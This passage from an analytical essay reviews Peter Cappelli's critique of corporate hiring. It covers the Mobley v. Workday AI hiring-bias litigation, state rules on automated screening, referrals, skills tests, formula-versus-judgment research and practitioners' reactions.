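Private lawsuits may keep up some of that pressure, and software makes them easier to bring on a large scale. A biased program can treat applicants to hundreds of employers in the same way, which gives them a common practice to challenge, while a biased recruiter affects the people whose applications he reads and may leave little record of why he rejected them.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and none of them hired him. Some rejections came within minutes or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automatic. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

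Title VII covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead on the theory that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday. She distinguished Workday's software, which allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others, from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants by age. Chang argues that the agent theory can survive the federal retreat because it rests on the statute and the ordinary legal meaning of the word. Chang would also hold a vendor liable if recruiters can ignore its recommendations but almost never do.

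In her latest ruling on vendor liability, on June 22, 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law even though some live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also held that a vendor's liability for its own conduct under California law doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

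Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring, and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs can't easily check those tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data. Evidence about a hiring tool's bias can therefore be as hard to get as evidence about how well it predicts job performance.

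More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to reject much larger classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The first argument could seriously damage the plaintiffs' case. The second is weaker because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so their accounts can't show whether the software raised the rejection rate. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

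Even if the plaintiffs win, the ruling might not confirm Cappelli's account of how bias arises. One of the disputed features compares a résumé with a job posting, which doesn't require a model of a company's past top performers.

### State and city rules

California wrote a version of the agency theory into its employment regulations in October 2025. Chang explains that under these regulations, an agent includes anyone who carries out a traditional employer function, including through an automated system. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

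Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has compared the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Mills reports fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool predicts job performance.

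## What Cappelli recommends and how HR practitioners responded

Employers therefore have to find out for themselves whether their hires turn out well. Cappelli explains how to do this, but his advice starts earlier, with the jobs a company could fill from within.

### Filling jobs from within

Cappelli recommends that employers post every opening internally and track how many they fill with current employees. In the article that SHRM reprinted, he explains that companies set up internal job boards during the dot-com boom to keep people from leaving, and didn't let managers know when a subordinate was looking. During the Great Recession few people quit, and many companies went back to letting managers block internal moves.

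Cappelli's evidence for posting jobs internally comes from JR Keller of Cornell University, who found in *Posting and Slotting* (2018) that managers who filled a job with someone they already had in mind got weaker performers than managers who posted it. Cappelli's explanation is that few companies know what their own employees can do. He doesn't mention that posting also costs more because people who win a job in open competition negotiate higher pay.

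Keller also writes that employers fill more than half of jobs internally, while Cappelli says they fill a third or less. The two may be counting different things. If Keller's figure is more accurate, internal promotion has declined much less than Cappelli claims.

More internal hiring would mostly help people who already have better-paid jobs. The research network WorkRise summarizes a study by Wilmers and Kimball, who found that people in lower-paid occupations gain more from switching employers.

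Some companies try to keep employees by predicting who is about to leave. Vendors such as Jobvite search social media for clues, like an updated LinkedIn profile. Cappelli doesn't settle whether this is ethical, but points out that a private detective who followed a candidate around would also collect only public information.

### Attracting fewer applicants

When a company does hire from outside, Cappelli wants it to keep recruiters who can tell a manager that a job doesn't need ten years of experience. He also wants it to take down advertisements for "phantom jobs", which it has already filled or never had. Companies leave these up to collect résumés, which wastes applicants' time and makes the labor market look tighter than it is.

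He then recommends discouraging people who wouldn't suit the job from applying. Recruiters and vendors estimate that only about 2% of applicants receive offers, yet employers keep trying to attract more applicants. Every application costs money to process and adds legal risk. Cappelli suggests giving people an honest preview of the work, including the unpleasant parts, an idea the psychologist John Wanous proposed more than a generation ago. Google and Marriott have done this with games. Texas Instruments let people see their test scores before applying, and those with low scores tended not to apply.

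A job preview can be as useful as a test if it discourages the right people. Suppose 100 people are considering a job and half would succeed. A preview discourages 25 of the 50 who would fail, but only 5 of the 50 who would succeed. Of the 70 who still apply, 45 would succeed, so an employer hiring from them at random would choose well 64% of the time. To match that without the preview, the employer would need to use a test that has a correlation of 0.2 with performance and hire only the top-scoring tenth.

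If the preview discourages good and bad candidates equally, the employer has fewer people to choose from and they are no better on average. This is a risk because good candidates often have other offers. Cappelli gives no figures on whether Google, Marriott or Texas Instruments ended up with better employees.

### Passive candidates and referrals

In a 2015 LinkedIn survey of more than 20,000 recruiting professionals, 86% said their organizations focused at least to some extent on passive candidates. Cappelli thinks employers do this because they suspect something is wrong with anyone who wants to leave a job. He reports that passive candidates in the survey named more money as the main thing that would make them move, while active candidates named better work and career opportunities. More of the active candidates also said they were passionate about their work, but job seekers have good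 reason to say so. More convincingly, Cappelli says he knows of no evidence that passive candidates become better employees, and that a company can check this in its own records.

Cappelli is also skeptical of employee referrals. He cites research by Emilio Castilla and colleagues, who found that when referred workers do better, they do so because the people who referred them help them settle in. According to Glassdoor, referred workers at the call center Castilla studied handled calls faster at first but were about as courteous and accurate as the others, and the two groups' performance converged over time. Castilla told Knowledge at Wharton that a referred worker's performance also suffered when the referrer left. Cappelli therefore suggests paying referral bonuses only after about six months.

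*You'd Be Perfect for This* (2013) explains the advantage differently, using data from nine large companies in trucking, high tech and call centers. Referred workers were 10–30% less likely to quit. They performed about the same as other workers on everyday measures but substantially better on rare, important ones, such as obtaining patents and avoiding truck accidents. The researchers attribute this mainly to selection, meaning that referrals help a company find people who suit the job. Cappelli presents only Castilla's explanation, and an employer that followed him too readily might give up a good source of hires.

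Cappelli also warns that referrals can produce a homogeneous workforce, because people tend to know others like themselves. Glassdoor cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of one company in which 64% of referrals shared the referrer's gender and 72% shared their ethnicity. A workforce's makeup alone could produce a gender figure close to 64%. If 70% of employees were men, referrals that matched that makeup would share the referrer's gender 58% of the time.

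### Skills tests and managers who override them

Cappelli's main advice for assessing applicants is to test whether they can do specific things the job requires, such as speak French or write a simple program. He reports that only 40% of employers test skills or general abilities, while 74% test for drugs. He adds that when employers do use tests, managers often ignore the results, which leads to worse hires.

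In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. Applicants filled in a vendor's online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behavior at work. The vendor had identified which answers predicted later success, and its algorithm used them to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

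The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet. New hires stayed about 25% longer once a location had the test. That was valuable to these companies, because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training.

The researchers then counted how often each manager went against the ratings. Suppose a manager has three green applicants and two yellow ones for two jobs, and hires one of each. That manager has passed over two greens for a yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have counted as six, so the manager's exception rate is two out of a possible six, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) above average hired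 people who stayed for about 6% less time.

The study was observational, and the researchers couldn't see job offers, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned the job down. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. Green applicants whom managers passed over and hired later also stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them. The researchers caution that managers' judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

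Cappelli's summary of this study doesn't mention that the "worse" hires were people who left sooner, rather than people who did the job badly. For about a quarter of the hires, the researchers also had data on output per hour, and green, yellow and red workers produced about the same amount. The summary also omits that the test was a vendor's proprietary algorithm, the kind of product he warns about in his next paragraph, rather than a simple check of skills. It differed from the products he criticizes because the vendor had compared applicants' answers with how they later performed.

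### Fixed formulas and personal judgment

An employer with test scores, interview ratings and work histories has to combine them. A manager can do this by judgment, perhaps giving more weight to the interview for one candidate and to experience for another. Or the employer can use a formula with the same weights for every candidate.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that had used both a formula and human judgment to combine data. The people making the judgments generally had at least as much information as the formula used, and were familiar with the jobs and organizations.

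| What they tried to predict | Correlation using a formula | Correlation using judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If half of all applicants would succeed and the employer hires the top tenth, raising the correlation with job performance from 0.28 to 0.44 increases the number of successful hires per 100 from 69 to about 80.

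Human judgment predicts less well than a formula largely because people are inconsistent. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula built from an expert's own past judgments predicted better than the expert did, because it applied the expert's usual weights every time. So a program trained on recruiters' decisions may do somewhat better than the recruiters, although it will also repeat any bias they share.

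The size of the formula's advantage over judgment is uncertain. In a sample of 208 people, the two had almost equal correlations with job performance, at 0.39 for the formula and 0.37 for judgment. In a sample of 35, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.35, but a formula fitted to so few people can look much better than it is. When Kuncel and colleagues made their strictest adjustment for this problem, the formula's average advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but judgment didn't do better on either.

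This advice suits small employers, which rarely make enough hires to validate a tool. They can take the weights from published research or average the opinions of several experts, but they have to stick to the formula afterwards.

Both studies favor scoring by rule over managers' discretion, so they are consistent with an objection to unchecked tools but not to algorithms in general. Kuncel and colleagues also write that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. The experiment in the Philippines used the opposite arrangement, with AI conducting the interviews and recruiters making the decisions.

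Cappelli tells employers to ask vendors for evidence that their products predict who will be a good employee. John Sumser of the newsletter HRExaminer estimated that companies received five to seven pitches a day from vendors applying data science to HR. Even good evidence can go out of date, because applicants learn how to score well on a test. After Lloyds Bank introduced a virtual-reality assessment, the company JobTestPrep offered to coach people for it.

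### Fewer, more consistent interviews

Cappelli cites Glassdoor research showing that the time employers spend on interviews almost doubled after 2009. He recommends holding fewer interviews and asking every candidate the same questions, mainly about past behavior relevant to the job. Interviewers who make up questions as they go are more likely to be influenced by their biases. The sociologist Lauren Rivera found that interviewers at elite professional services firms gave a lot of weight to hobbies, particularly those of the rich. Many employers also want candidates who fit their culture, but few can say what that culture is. Cappelli asks whether fraternity membership should count as experience of working with others, as a sign of elitism, or not at all.

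Later research has strengthened the case for structured interviews. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined earlier estimates and concluded that selection methods are still useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* reports that in the new estimates, structured interviews may be the strongest predictor, ahead of cognitive ability.

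The estimates fell because of a change in how researchers apply a statistical correction. When an employer hires only the top scorers on a test, the narrow range of scores shrinks the correlation between scores and job performance, and researchers can correct it, for instance from 0.08 back up to 0.2. But many studies test existing employees, whom the company chose in some other way. Their scores vary almost as much as applicants' do, so an observed correlation of 0.2 is already about right, and the same correction would wrongly raise it to about 0.44.

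Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers often overcorrected in this way. Critics reply that Sackett's team dropped the correction too readily and should have accounted for differences in job complexity. If the critics are right, cognitive ability may replace structured interviews as the top-ranked predictor. Structured interviews would still predict at least as well as Sackett's team estimates, because restoring the correction can only raise an estimate.

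### Is prediction all that interviews are for?

In *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2023), Bhargava and Assadi defend interviews on different grounds. They accept that interviewers predict performance poorly and that algorithms often do better. But they argue, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that making a choice can have value apart from its results. If you choose a present for your partner, it means something because you chose it, even if your partner would have picked a better one. Bhargava and Assadi think choosing the people you work with is similar. They add that it can be demeaning to be denied a decision that people in your position normally make.

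This is a reasonable argument for letting people choose their colleagues, but it isn't specifically an argument for interviews. Bhargava and Assadi acknowledge that a manager who chose based on tests or work samples would keep the same value. By their reasoning, a company also gives up that value when it leaves the decision to an outside headhunter, which would count against some of the outsourcing Cappelli criticizes. Many employees never had a say in hiring, so they have less to lose.

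Most of Cappelli's advice still holds, because he wants to improve interviews, not abolish them. His advice conflicts with Kuncel's findings if an employer lets a formula make the final decision. Bhargava and Assadi suggest that an algorithm could do the first screening and a person could make the final choice. Hiring would be somewhat less accurate whenever managers chose badly, but an employer could limit the loss by letting them choose only among the highest scorers.

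Bhargava and Assadi are less convincing when they say that structured interviews are not much more successful in practice than unstructured ones. They cite Cappelli as calling structured interviews the hardest technique to get right, but he wrote that about interviews in general, and he recommends consistent questions as the remedy.

### Tracking the results

Cappelli's last step is to find out how the hires turned out and trace the results back to where the hires came from. His model is the Indian conglomerate Tata, which identifies the colleges that supply the employees who perform best, stay longest and accept the lowest starting pay.

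Cappelli's simpler suggestion is to ask supervisors whether they would hire the same person again. This is cheap, but a supervisor who chose the person may not want to admit a mistake. The answers will be more useful if they come from someone who wasn't involved in the hiring decision and hasn't seen the original test scores.

### How practitioners and commentators responded

The assessment vendor OutMatch, now part of Harver, agreed "wholeheartedly" with Cappelli in an undated blog post that employers don't consistently measure the quality of their hires. The post's author compared these employers to diners who judge a restaurant by its speed and prices without tasting the food. The post did not address his warning about vendors, and it ended with an offer of a white paper on hiring metrics. The author had also discussed the article with a friend who led a recruiting team and "was not particularly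 interested or concerned".

The headhunter Nick Corcodilos concluded on his website, Ask The Headhunter, that employers' hiring systems don't work and that job seekers should approach managers directly instead. In the comments, he argued that companies pay HR to deliver applicants, not good hires. A reader from a staffing firm described a client that had lost every new hire of the past four years and still expected the firm to find people who would stay. Another reader suggested that candidates ask employers what percentage of their hires work out.

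Corcodilos's advice may help an individual candidate, but it works against what Cappelli wants from employers. A candidate who reaches a manager directly may avoid the skills test and the consistent questions along with a bad keyword filter.

The economist Timothy Taylor summarized the article with approval on his blog, Conversable Economist, in May 2019. He took it as a reason to doubt economists' frequent assumption that profit-seeking companies will find reasonably cost-effective ways to hire. He also described how Goldman Sachs was using recorded video interviews, with standardized questions, for its first round of student hiring. Abhijit Bhaduri, who had interviewed Cappelli in 2010, wrote an approving post in June 2019 and repeated the advice to ask managers whether they would hire the same employee again.

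None of these writers disputed Cappelli's main argument, but a few blog posts can't show what HR practitioners in general thought of it. People who disagreed, like the recruiting leader in the OutMatch post, may not have bothered to reply.

Some practitioners had made a similar complaint before Cappelli. In *Putting an End to Bad Talent Management* (2018), Rotolo, Church and colleagues, who included industrial psychologists at PepsiCo and 3M, objected to companies adopting fashionable tools with little or no research behind them. They gave the example of a fictional start-up that sells "the brain science of millennials" to a head of HR and guarantees no adverse impact. They also blamed their own field for being slow to study new products. Only 10% of the main articles in one of its journals from 2008 to 2016 dealt with emerging practices that lacked research support. Researchers would have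 to produce some of the evidence that Cappelli tells employers to demand.

Industrial psychologists haven't agreed on what evidence to demand for AI tools. SIOP (2024) published an account of a discussion among 30 to 40 people at its 2023 conference. They largely agreed that employers shouldn't use internet data about applicants without their knowledge. They agreed less on whether a tool needs a theory behind it, and they didn't settle what level of accuracy is acceptable. An HR manager who follows Cappelli's advice and asks for proof may therefore have trouble judging the reply.

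HR departments may only now be starting to ask vendors for evidence that their tools work. In October 2026 Matt Poepsel, a vice president at the assessment company The Predictive Index, predicted that 2027 would be the year HR "starts checking the receipts" on its AI tools. He told Human Resources Director that HR teams would want proof that the tools work and don't discriminate, and that he didn't expect many vendors to have a satisfying answer. This is one vendor's forecast, not a survey of buyers, but it suggests he thinks most HR teams haven't been asking for such proof so far.
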